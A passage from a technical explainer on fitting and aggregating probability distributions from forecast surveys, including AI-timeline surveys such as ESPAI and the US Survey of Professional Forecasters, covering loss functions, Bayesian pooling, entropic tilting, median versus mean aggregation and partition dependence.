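−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Each log loss term is smallest when qᵢ equals pᵢ, and it grows without limit as qᵢ approaches 0 or 1. Under squared error, fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% is about as bad as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. Under log loss, the first error adds more than 25 times as much to the total as the second. Adamczewski found that log loss avoided the extreme odds ratios.

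But it can't make the curve pass through all three points. The table shows the result for the imaginary respondent who gave 10, 20 and 150 years.

| | By 10 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | By 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 50% to 90% | 90% |
| Gamma, squared error | 10% | 50% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| Gamma, log loss | 21% | 35% | 61% | 92% |

Log loss restores the long tail but moves the person's median from 20 years to about 35. Neither fit would describe this respondent well, though the log-loss fit avoids near-certainty about something they doubted.

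"Never" answers cause the same problem. Suppose someone gives 20 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, and the analyst records "never" as 100 million years. The best squared-error gamma still matches the first two points and misses the third, which adds a squared error of only 0.01. It reaches 90% after about 100 years, so the "never" has no effect on the curve. Fitting with log loss would stretch the whole curve towards a date the analyst made up. Giving each person a separate probability of "never", as in a cure model, would fit their answers much better.

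### Why the group curve barely changes

Despite these errors, Adamczewski found that switching the loss function from squared error to log loss hardly changed the combined forecast of all respondents. Weibull curves, generalised gamma curves and curves that match every answer exactly also gave similar combined forecasts.

The effect is probably small because most of the individual fits are acceptable. Adamczewski estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for somewhat more than 15% of the fixed-probabilities answers. If the curves for 15% of respondents show 100% instead of 90% at the same date, the average rises by only 1.5 percentage points. The errors can be larger between the stated dates, as the 50-year column in the table shows, but they affect few people at any one date. Adamczewski still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, since several of the gamma errors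 lean clearly in one direction.

This dispute therefore mostly doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the average curve, but it does matter to anyone who uses the individual curves. The imaginary respondent's 10% and 90% dates are 140 years apart, whereas the squared-error gamma puts them 25 years apart. An analyst who used such curves to divide the total variation into uncertainty within people and disagreement between them would underestimate the uncertainty within people. The same error could distort a comparison of a few dozen respondents, or a study of whether people with long tails also worry less about AI. It would also affect any plot of the range of individual curves, such as the band Adamczewski recommends, which covers the middle half of the curves.

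### Curves that pass through every point

Adamczewski tried the generalised gamma, which adds a third parameter to the gamma, and concluded from many attempts, but without a proof, that it can't match every set of three points. Adamczewski then developed a family of "flexible distributions" based on interpolation, which can match any number of points exactly. The mathematics is proprietary, but the fitted ESPAI curves are public.

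Dreksler and colleagues used published methods for their survey on AI and subjective experience. They had planned to fit gamma curves but abandoned the plan because of the misfit. They first removed the very late dates and incomplete answers, along with forecasts in which the probability fell over time. They then tried four types of curve in order and kept the first that came close enough to a person's answers:

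1. A *metalog* distribution, which defines the date as a function of the probability, so that an analyst can solve for a curve through the stated points directly.
2. A Johnson quantile-parameterised distribution, another curve built from stated quantiles, which they tried only for fixed-probabilities answers.
3. A mixture of three skewed normal curves, with twelve parameters.
4. A lognormal curve that can shift along the time axis.

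A mixture counted as close enough if it came within one percentage point of every stated probability. The other curves had to come within one year of every stated date. The metalog met this test for 812 of the 1,223 respondents (66%), the shifted lognormal for another 194, the mixture for 90 and the Johnson distribution for 18. No curve met it for the remaining 109 (9%), and the team left them out of the analyses that used fitted curves.

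Leaving people out may have changed the results more than the choice of curve did. Among members of the public who received the fixed-years question, the average stated probability that such an AI system would exist by 2100 was 57.6%, but the fitted curves averaged 64.0%. For AI researchers, the figures were 61.1% and 65.9%. Every accepted curve had to agree closely with its respondent's answers, so most of the gap probably comes from the people left out. For example, someone who answers 0% for every date provides almost no information for fitting a curve, and dropping such people raises the average.

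Even an exact fit barely constrains the probabilities for dates beyond the last answer. A three-term metalog with a lower limit of zero passes through all three of the imaginary respondent's points, at 10, 20 and 150 years, and gives a 76% chance by 50 years. It reaches 99% only after about 1,800 years, but another smooth curve through the same points could reach 99% in 300. Clements cites a criticism by Bassetti and colleagues that applies to all of these procedures. Analysts choose one curve per person and then treat it as known, ignoring their uncertainty about its type and parameters.

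## Bayesian reconstruction

Bayesian methods keep many possible distributions instead of choosing a single best fit. The analyst weights each one by how plausible it seemed beforehand and how well it matches the survey answers, then reports the whole weighted set.

### A lognormal curve with a prior

The lognormal gives the simplest case. It has two parameters: μ, the logarithm of the median date, and σ, which controls how widely the dates spread around it. Before looking at the answers, the analyst chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of μ and σ. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with L, the multinomial likelihood of the ticks. The result is the *posterior*, the analyst's distribution over the same parameters after seeing the answers:

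posterior(μ, σ) ∝ prior(μ, σ) × L(μ, σ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For the invented survey, suppose the prior gives every value of μ equal weight and centres σ on 1, with a 95% probability that σ is within a factor of 1.6 of 1. The posterior then puts the median at about 38 years (95% interval 30 to 48) and the 90% quantile at about 150 years (95% interval 100 to 230).

Averaging F(t) over the posterior gives the *predictive curve*, the probability that one more respondent from the same population would expect the milestone by year t. The variation in F(t) across the posterior gives a band around that curve.

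| Years from now | Predictive curve | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42% | 34% to 50% |
| 50 | 60% | 51% to 69% |
| 100 | 81% | 72% to 89% |
| 200 | 93% | 87% to 98% |

The band is too narrow at 30 and 200 years because it reflects uncertainty about the lognormal's μ and σ, but not about whether the lognormal is the right family. At 30 years, the 100 answers allow anything from 30% to 60% without any assumption about shape, so the band's extra precision comes from assuming a lognormal. At 200 years, the maximum-likelihood Weibull for the same answers reaches 99.3%, which is outside the band.

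The prior for σ affects the 90% quantile far more than the median. The next table repeats the calculation with three equally tight priors for σ. It also shows results for a survey with the same shares but a tenth as many respondents, with one person in the first bin, two in the second, three in the third and four in the last.

| Centre of the prior for σ | 90% quantile ÷ median at that σ | Median, 100 people | 90% quantile, 100 people | Median, 10 people | 90% quantile, 10 people |
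|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 36 | 125 | 34 | 85 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 38 | 150 | 38 | 150 |
| 2 | 13 | 39 | 190 | 47 | 500 |

With 100 respondents, changing the prior moves the median by 3 years and the 90% quantile by 65 years. The median lies between the bin limits at 20 and 50 years, where the answers determine F. The 90% quantile lies beyond the last limit, so the analyst can estimate it only by extrapolating the curve, and σ determines how far the curve extends. With 10 respondents, the 90% quantile mostly reflects the prior.

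### The part of the tail that no answer can change

More respondents would reduce the influence of the prior for σ but would not help determine the shape of the curve inside the open bin. Let q be the share of respondents whose dates lie beyond 50 years, and let w be the fraction of those whose dates lie beyond 200. The likelihood depends on q but not on w. A million respondents would determine q to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but if the analyst gives w a separate prior, the posterior for w would still be identical to that prior.

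The lognormal's formula determines w from μ and σ, so once the answers fix those two, w must be about 15%. This information about dates beyond 200 years comes from the choice of the lognormal family, though it appears to come from the answers.

Closing an open bin at a fixed point has the same effect as a very confident prior, because it gives no probability to outcomes beyond that point, even if many forecasters consider them possible. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023), which uses growth forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, closes each open bin two standard deviations of GDP growth beyond its known limit.

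### How forecasters turn beliefs into reported probabilities

Surveys that collect probabilities from each person need a more elaborate model, because the reported numbers are approximate. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) uses a simple version, which assumes that respondents mentally draw 100 values from their own normal distribution and report how many fall into each bin. Someone whose true probability for a bin is 50% would then typically report a figure about 5 percentage points off.

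Bassetti and colleagues built a fuller model for the US SPF. They assume that each forecaster has a distribution in mind that is a mixture of two normal curves:

F(y) = (1 − ω) × Φ((y − μ)/σ₁) + ω × Φ((y − μ − μ_δ)/σ₂)

The second curve, with weight ω, allows the forecast to be lopsided, have a fat tail or have two separate humps. The forecaster's true probability for a bin, ν, is the difference in F between the bin's two limits.

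The reported figures can differ from ν in two ways. A forecaster may round a small probability down to zero, and the model makes this more likely the smaller ν is. The prior sets the chance of reporting zero at about 5% when ν is 2.5%, and never above 20%. The forecaster then spreads the full 100% over the remaining bins with random error, modeled with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for shares that add up to 1. A true 50% typically comes out 2.5 points too high or too low, and the prior caps this typical error at 5 points.

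The Bayesian model allows for the possibility that a reported zero is a small probability rounded down, but gives it a low weight. Suppose a forecaster reports 30% for inflation of 2 to 3 percent and 70% for 3 to 4 percent. The triangle method gives a standard deviation of 0.33 points and rules out inflation above 4 percent. If the forecaster really gave 2.5% to inflation above 4 percent and rounded it away, a normal curve with 30% of its probability below 3 percent and 2.5% above 4 percent would have a standard deviation of 0.40 points and a variance almost 50% larger.

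Bassetti and colleagues concede that the Dirichlet error fits poorly with how most forecasters report, which is in round numbers. The Dirichlet error produces figures like 29.3% as readily as 30%.

### Grouping forecasters into types

The model has seven parameters per person: five for the two normal curves, one for the size of the reporting error and one for the tendency to report zeros. Most forecasters give non-zero probabilities to only a few bins, too few to estimate seven parameters. Bassetti and colleagues therefore assume that forecasters fall into types whose members share the same parameters. For example, a type might combine a high expected inflation rate, little uncertainty and careful reporting. Each person's estimates then draw on the answers of similar people, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

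Nobody knows the number of types in advance, so the model allows for infinitely many and gives most of them negligible weight. The first type receives a random fraction v₁ of all forecasters, the second a random fraction v₂ of those left over, and so on:

wₖ = vₖ × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₖ₋₁)

The parameter ψ₀ controls how quickly the weights shrink. If it is close to zero, everyone belongs to one type, and if it is very large, the analyst in effect fits each person separately. Bassetti and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the average weights one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. The expected number of types among 30 forecasters under this prior is about four.

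No formula gives the posterior directly, so a computer samples from it by repeating these steps many times:

1. Draw new weights for the types, given how many forecasters each type currently has.
2. Draw a random threshold for each forecaster, somewhere below the weight of that person's current type. Only types with weights above the threshold remain available to that forecaster. Because the weights add up to 1, their number is always finite.
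3. Draw new parameters for each type, favouring values that explain the answers of its members.
4. Reassign each forecaster to one of the available types, with a probability proportional to how well that type explains the person's answer.

Each round produces a complete curve for every forecaster. The curves from thousands of rounds make up the posterior, and their variation shows how much uncertainty remains given the answers. A forecaster's assigned type can change between rounds, so one person's curves may come from several types.

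As the number of forecasters grows, the model's posterior provably converges on the true distribution of reported answers, even if the assumed normal curves or error distribution are somewhat wrong. Bassetti and colleagues note that this result applies to the group, not to any one forecaster, and that it determines F only at the bin limits. Recovering the curve between those limits would also require ever more and ever narrower bins.

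### What the Bayesian fit changed

Bassetti and colleagues applied the model to SPF forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, analysing each survey and each variable separately. They compared the results with those from the usual method, which fits a normal or beta curve to each forecaster's answer by least squares. In the second quarter of 2019, one forecaster gave some probability to a fall in output of 1 to 2 percent in 2020, the rest to growth of 1 to 3 percent, and none to anything in between. Neither a normal nor a beta curve fits such an answer well. For another forecaster, who used nearly all the bins and didn't round, the three methods roughly agreed.

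Across the whole sample, the beta method gave lower estimates of forecasters' uncertainty, partly because it allows no probability in bins where someone reported zero. The difference affects the much-studied question of whether forecasters are overconfident. One test divides the square of each forecast error by the variance of that person's distribution. This ratio averages 1 if people judge their own uncertainty correctly, and more than 1 if they are overconfident.

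| Quarters ahead | Output growth, Bayesian | Output growth, beta | Inflation, Bayesian | Inflation, beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

For forecasts two years ahead, the Bayesian fit roughly halves the apparent overconfidence. One quarter ahead, forecasters look overconfident under the beta fit but slightly too cautious under the Bayesian fit. A few forecasters probably account for much of the gap between the two methods. A forecaster who misses by one point with a standard deviation of 0.25 contributes a ratio of 16, so methods that produce very narrow curves inflate the average.

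Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), which summarises the Bayesian results, puts overconfidence at a factor of two to four for forecasts one to two years ahead. But the standard errors are large, and for inflation the 90% interval includes 1 (no overconfidence) at every horizon. The beta estimate for inflation one quarter ahead is 4.4 with a standard error of 2.9, so the true value could easily be 1 there too.

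Other conclusions barely depend on the method. Bassetti and colleagues also tested whether forecasters who report more uncertainty make larger errors, where a coefficient of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For output growth, the coefficient was 0.94 one quarter ahead but 0.07 two years ahead, which is almost no relationship. The beta curves showed the same pattern. The results also hardly changed in a regression that gave less weight to forecasters whose standard deviation the model could estimate only imprecisely, a check that requires a method that measures the uncertainty of its own estimates.

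### The cost of pooling for an outlier

Pooling helps most with sparse answers. Clements discarded SPF forecasters who used fewer than three bins, but a Bayesian analyst can keep them and use similar people's answers to fill in what is missing. This may make a person with unusual beliefs look like everyone else.

The simplest form of pooling, with one bell-shaped group, shows the size of the effect. The estimate for each person is a weighted average of their own answer and the group's:

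estimate = k × own answer + (1 − k) × group average, where k = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between people and s is the error in one person's answer. Suppose an AI survey has a typical median of 40 years and τ is 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. A respondent whose true median is 400 years gives detailed, careful answers, so s is 0.2. Then k is 0.94 and the estimate is about 350 years. If the same person answers only one vague question, s might be 0.8. Then k is 0.5 and the estimate is 126 years, less than a third of their true median.

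Such an estimate is sensible if the respondent comes from the same bell-shaped distribution as everyone else, because most extreme answers in a noisy survey partly reflect noise, but it is a bad one if sceptics form a separate group. Types reduce the problem because a sceptic can belong to a different type from the majority. However, the prior favours existing types. If 29 forecasters all belong to one type and ψ₀ is 1, the prior probability that the thirtieth starts a new type is 1 in 30. The thirtieth forecaster's answer must then be 29 times as probable under a new type as under the existing one to make the odds even. A sceptic's answer can meet that threshold if it is detailed, but may not if it is vague.

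Pooling also can't supply information that no respondent gave. Many respondents to the 2023 ESPAI put no more than 10% on full automation of labor within 50 years, the last date on their form. Pooling their answers would give a better estimate of F(50) for each of them, but none of them stated a probability for any later date.

### Entropic tilting

A different approach starts with a complete forecast from a statistical model and adjusts it as little as possible to agree with the survey. Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2022), in *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?*, used this method, called *entropic tilting*, on the average SPF answers. Their starting model centres on the SPF's point forecasts and derives its uncertainty from past errors in those forecasts. It produces 300,000 simulated outcomes, all with the same weight. Tilting gives them new weights so that the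 weighted share in each bin equals the share the forecasters reported. Many sets of weights would do this, and the method chooses the set that minimises

Σ (new weight) × ln(new weight / old weight)

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing changes and grows as the new weights move away from the old ones. For a single forecast, the solution is simple:

new weight = old weight × (reported share of the bin / model's share of the bin)

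Tilting multiplies the model's curve within each bin by that bin's own constant, so the curve keeps its shape there. In the invented survey, the maximum-likelihood lognormal puts 39.4% of respondents beyond 50 years. Tilting multiplies that part of the curve by 0.400/0.394, which moves the 90% quantile from 148 to 150 years. Tilting the maximum-likelihood Weibull in the same way moves its 90% quantile from 105 to 106 years. Both tilted curves match all four reported shares exactly, but their 90% quantiles are still 44 years apart.

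Clark and colleagues had much narrower bins, and their starting model mattered less. For 2008 growth, forecast in the third quarter of 2007, they tried two starting models, one with time-varying volatility and one with constant volatility. The resulting curves were noticeably different before tilting but very similar afterwards.

The extra information did little to improve accuracy, however. Tilting reduced errors in output growth forecasts by at most 2%, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Inflation forecasts became roughly 3% to 5% worse. Output forecasts improved by about 5% between 2009 and 2016, when the bins implied slower growth than the point forecasts and growth was slow. Clark and colleagues also tried the more common method, fitting a beta curve to the bins and tilting to its mean, variance and skewness. This method did no better for output growth and slightly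 worse for inflation.

These tests were possible because inflation and growth figures are published every quarter. An analyst of AI timelines has no record of past errors to build a starting model from, and no outcomes to check the tilted curve against.

### Refitting under several priors

The Bayesian approach has advantages over a single fitted curve. It reports how uncertain the curve is, can use answers that other methods discard, and doesn't take a reported zero literally. But its output looks equally smooth everywhere, so a reader who sees the predictive curve for the invented survey can't tell that the answers support it up to 50 years and that the prior and the lognormal formula determine the rest.

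The remedy is to refit the model under different assumptions and report which estimates change. In the invented survey, the share of respondents who expect the milestone within 30 years is 41% or 42% under all three priors for σ, and 40% under the maximum-likelihood Weibull. The median stays between 36 and 39 years, but the 90% quantile ranges from 105 to 190 years, and the share beyond 200 years ranges from under 1% to about 10%. An analyst could publish the 30-year share and the median with some confidence, but should give the 90% quantile and the share beyond 200 years only as ranges, along with the assumptions that produce each end.

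Bassetti and colleagues recommend such checks for every application of their method. They refitted their model with half the reporting error, twice the reporting error, and three normal curves per forecaster instead of two. The main results about overconfidence held up, but estimates for some individuals changed, including those for one who in late 2008 had put 80% on the lowest open bin for 2009 inflation. The original fit had already given that person a very wide band in the lower tail, and a different prior changed the curve itself.

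## Combining many people into one curve

After fitting a curve for each respondent, an analyst has to combine hundreds of curves into one. A *vertical* method picks a date and combines the respondents' probabilities for that date. A *horizontal* method picks a probability, such as 50%, and combines the dates at which the respondents reach it.

### Three rules applied to three people

Mean aggregation averages the probabilities at each date, and median aggregation takes the middle one. A third rule, the *geometric mean of odds*, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds of all n respondents, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

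pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

Suppose three people give these chances that a milestone will arrive:

| | By 10 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | By 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early person | 40% | 80% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Middle person | 5% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Late person | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 15% | 37% | 58% | 70% |
| Median | 5% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3% | 21% | 65% | 93% |

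The mean curve starts above the median curve because the person with the early forecast pulls it up, and ends below it because the person with the late forecast pulls it down. The median curve is therefore steeper and suggests more certainty. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the 2023 ESPAI for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations on the form.

The rules also react differently to extreme answers. If the late person's first answer were 1% instead of 0.1%, the mean would rise from 15.0% to 15.3% and the median would stay at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would roughly double, from 3.2% to 6.6%. The geometric mean's sensitivity helps only if people can tell a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

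The blog post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* favors the geometric mean of odds, partly because the pooled forecast then responds to new evidence as a single Bayesian's would. Suppose new evidence triples everyone's odds of success within 20 years. The geometric mean gives 44% whether the analyst pools before or after the update. The mean gives 50% if people update first and 64% if the analyst pools first. For a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of people also gives the same answer in either order, because tripling everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle. The post is therefore wrong to call this property unique to the geometric mean. It recommends the mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and mentions the median as an option when the data contain badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't remove.

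### Why two methods fail on ESPAI answers

A single answer of 0% makes the pooled odds zero, whatever everyone else answers, and a single 100% makes them infinite. If both occur, the pooled odds are undefined. Adamczewski found that at nearly every date, many of the fitted ESPAI curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. More precise arithmetic would not solve this, because many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves.

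An analyst can replace the extreme values with milder ones, a technique called *winsorizing*, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement value. If the late person above had answered 0% for the first 10 years, replacing that answer with 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% would give a group figure of 6.6%, 3.2% or 1.5%. Adamczewski also found that the ordinary mean of the ESPAI curves roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with each person's probabilities limited to between about 10% and 90%. This counts against the mean, since half the respondents had answered questions about exactly 10% and 90%.

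Averaging years fails because a few enormous answers, including "never" recorded as 100 million years, dominate the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, against a median of 20 years, and the mean for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* notes that a few very wide confidence intervals can similarly dominate an average of people's interval endpoints. It proposes turning each interval into a distribution and mixing the distributions, which amounts to mean aggregation. Of the horizontal methods, Adamczewski could apply only the median of years.

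Medians taken separately for each bin may not add up to 100%. If three people each put 100% on a different one of three bins, the median in every bin is 0%. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP reports averages for its questions with several categories because averages add up to 100%. An analyst who wants a median curve should take the median of the cumulative probabilities at each bin edge. These medians never decrease from one edge to the next.

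### ESPAI's headline dates under different rules

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, merging HLMI and FAOL into one milestone, using the median instead of the mean, and replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer.

| Milestone | Curves | Rule | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
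| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date in the FAOL row differs slightly from the published date of 2116. Adamczewski gives no dates for a curve with only one of the changes, but the curve type has little effect, and the figures in the table are enough to roughly separate the effects of the other two changes.

Most of the change in the 50% date comes from merging the two milestones. When Adamczewski applied the median and the flexible curves to each milestone separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published 2047 and 2116, so the averaging rule had little effect on them. The merged date of 2073 lies between the two.

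The averaging rule matters much more at the ends of the curve. If an analyst merges the milestones with equal weight and keeps the mean, the merged curve is the average of the first two rows. In 2110 it is at 65%, the average of 80% and 50%, so it reaches 80% only later. Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% in 2103, so using the median must have moved that date earlier by more than merging moved it later. In 2048, the merged mean would be about 35% (just over 50% for HLMI and just under 20% for FAOL), whereas the median curve is at 20%.

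As a result, the merged curve takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, while the HLMI curve takes 79. Merging makes the forecast look more certain, even though the two sets of answers disagree sharply.

This happens because the median ignores how far the minority is from the middle. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Suppose 52 of 101 people put the chance at 5% and the other 49 put it at 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 49%. If three people change their answer from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95% and the mean rises to 51%. The mean curve is better for readers who need to know how much weight experts give to a very early or very late arrival. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same curve whether the answers are combined vertically or horizontally.

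### Should the two milestones be merged?

The main argument for merging is that HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues observe that machines able to do every task could presumably do every occupation too, or would be close to it. Adamczewski adds that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, usually the earlier one. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 results, seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of them gave only HLMI while one gave both. Adamczewski also points out that earlier analyses already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ widely too.

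But the two questions had different instructions and lead-ins, and Grace and colleagues don't know which difference, if any, explains the gap of about 70 years. A merged curve also hides a conflict between the answers. If doing every task implies doing every occupation, FAOL can't arrive after HLMI, yet respondents put it decades later.

The merged date also depends on the weights. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give each milestone half the weight. Weighting every answer equally would give HLMI 69% of the weight and move the merged curve earlier. No evidence favours one set of weights, so 2073 is best read as a compromise for people who will quote only one date, and is best reported alongside the separate dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

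### The band around the mean and the range of opinion

The 95% band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average curve reflects only sampling error. If the probabilities that the 1,714 HLMI respondents give for some date have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 35/√1714, or about 0.8 points, and the band extends less than 2 points either side of the average. Grace and colleagues warn that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and that this doesn't mean predictions had converged.

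The range of opinion is far wider. In Adamczewski's merged analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for arrival by 2048, and between 25% and 100% for arrival by 2103. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, which varied between respondents and has a large effect on answers.

### Splitting the variance of the mean curve

The mean curve is the CDF of a date drawn by picking a respondent at random and then sampling from that person's distribution. Its variance is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of the individual means, which measures how much respondents' means disagree. This follows because a draw's deviation from the group mean equals its deviation from the person's own mean plus that mean's deviation from the group mean. When this sum is squared and averaged over people and draws, the cross term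 vanishes because each person's draws average to their own mean.

Murphy and colleagues found that the variance in LEAP's forecasts split almost evenly between within-person uncertainty and disagreement between people. They fitted a beta curve to each person's quantiles when the quantity had limits at both ends, and a gamma curve when it had one limit, then mixed the curves. The split varies by question. For the share of work hours that generative AI will assist, within-person uncertainty explained 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, it explained only 41%.

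The same algebra applies to the experts' errors. Write mᵢ for one expert's mean, m for the group's and y for the actual outcome:

average of (y − mᵢ)² = (y − m)² + disagreement

Whatever the outcome, the experts' average squared error can't be smaller than their disagreement. On the drug question, disagreement is 59/41, or 1.4 times, the average individual variance. If the fitted curves measure that variance well, the experts' squared errors will average at least 1.4 times their stated variance, so as a group they must have been overconfident on this question. Overall, the split is 49% disagreement to 51% individual variance, so their stated variances could match their errors only if the group's average were almost exactly right every time.

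Mean aggregation has the opposite bias. If individual variances matched individual errors, the group mean's expected squared error would be the average variance minus the disagreement. The mean curve's variance is the average variance plus the disagreement, so the curve would be too wide. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that mixing well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one. In practice, overconfident individuals can partly offset this.

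The split works for percentages but not for most AI timelines, because a single answer of "never" makes the variance of the date infinite, or very large if the analyst replaces it with a very late date.

### The link between median aggregation and point predictions

Adamczewski suspected that taking the median vertically or horizontally gives the same curve, but had no proof. There is a short proof for an odd number of respondents. Let qᵢ be the date when respondent i's curve first reaches 50%.

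1. Respondent i gives at least 50% by date t exactly when qᵢ is t or earlier.
2. The median probability at t is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 50%.
3. By step 1, this happens exactly when more than half of the dates qᵢ are t or earlier, which means that their median is t or earlier.

The median curve therefore reaches 50% at the median of the respondents' medians. The proof also works for any other probability, and for people who never reach 50%, whose date counts as infinitely late. With an even number of respondents, the usual median averages the two middle values, so the vertical and horizontal medians can differ. Suppose one of two people is certain of success in exactly 10 years and the other reaches 50% after 30 years. The vertical median reaches 50% at 10 years, while the horizontal median reaches it at 20. In a survey of hundreds, the two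 middle dates are usually so close that the difference hardly matters.

This result lets an analyst compare a survey that collected only one date per person with a modern survey that collected probabilities and aggregated them by median. If each date is the respondent's own median, the median of those dates is where the group's median curve would have reached 50% had the survey asked for full distributions, so it is comparable to the modern survey's 50% date. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of this kind for the year AGI arrives, though they assume that it arrives before 2100.

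The link doesn't extend to the rest of the curve. Suppose 101 people all hold the same lognormal distribution, with a median of 40 years and σ = 1. If they are asked for a single date, they all answer 40 years.

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the point predictions | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| Mean or median of the individual curves | 11 years | 40 years | 144 years |

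The point predictions form a single step from 0% to 100% at 40 years, while the combined curve rises gradually over more than a century. An analyst who compared the dates at which the two curves reach 10% would report a 29-year shift, although nobody's beliefs had changed.

The mean curve matches the median prediction here only because everyone agrees. Suppose three people have medians of 10, 60 and 80 years. If they are nearly certain of their dates, the mean curve reaches 50% at 60 years. If each person's forecast is lognormal with σ = 1, it reaches 50% at about 40 years. The point predictions are the same in both cases, and the median curve reaches 50% at 60 years in both. So the date from a mean curve depends on how unsure people are, which a single date doesn't show. In the 2023 ESPAI, the two rules gave similar 50% dates for each milestone, but they may not in other surveys.

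Even the median link holds only if each person's single date is their median. All 101 respondents would have answered 15 years if they had named their most likely date, or 66 years if they had named their mean.

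## How the bins on offer change the answers

Every rule for combining forecasts takes the recorded answers as given. Bounds and fitted curves can partly make up for the detail that coarse bins lose, but the survey form can also change the probabilities that people write down. The bounds and the curve may then describe the recorded answer perfectly and still misrepresent the belief behind it.

A randomised comparison can separate the two problems. Suppose one group of forecasters gets bins with limits at 10, 20 and 50 years, and another gets limits at 25, 50 and 100. Both forms have a limit at 50, so if they differ only in how much detail they record, the average probability for the first 50 years should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. If one group averages 60% and the other 50%, and the gap is too large to be sampling error, the forms have changed the answers. An analyst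 with only one group's data would not notice this effect.

### Scales as a source of information

In the two experiments of *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 adults and 79 employees to report their daily television viewing by ticking a range. People given a scale that covered longer times reported watching more than people whose scale began at "up to 30 minutes". Schwarz et al. (1991) explain that respondents take the middle of a scale to represent average behaviour and its ends to represent the extremes. Someone unsure of their own viewing can then place themselves relative to that supposed average. An AI researcher with no firm date in mind could use the bins on a form in the same way.

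The categories listed also influence the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), ran five studies in which people's answers leaned towards an equal split across those categories, a bias called *partition dependence*. They suspect that people start by giving each category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. A replication of related experiments, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, found partition dependence to varying degrees in every probability question except one about business.

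*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such answers as a mixture of a person's own belief and a prior. In a simple version with n categories, where λ is the weight on the equal split,

reported probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × (1/n)

If λ is 0.3, someone who believes the probabilities for the four bins of the invented survey are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% reports 14.5%, 21.5%, 28.5% and 35.5%. If the survey splits "more than 50 years" into "50 to 100", "100 to 200" and "more than 200", three of the six bins lie beyond 50 years, so the same person reports a total of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 43% for those three. The median interpolated from their answers rises from 35 to 42 years, while their beliefs imply 40.

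Anyone who knew λ could invert the formula to recover the first person's beliefs from the recorded answers. But a second person with a λ of zero who believes 14.5%, 21.5%, 28.5% and 35.5% would fill in the four-bin form identically. Every curve fits both sets of answers equally well, so no test on the recorded data can tell the two people apart.

### The halved inflation bins of 2014

Bin width seems to affect even the answers of professional forecasters, who know their subject and answer the same questions every quarter. In the first quarter of 2014, the organisers of the US SPF halved the width of the bins for inflation in the GDP deflator (a price index for everything the economy produces), from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Knüppel and Pavlova used this change to estimate the effect of bin width on measured uncertainty. They fitted a curve to each forecaster's probabilities, averaged the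 variances across forecasters and took the square root. Uncertainty measured this way fell by about a third.

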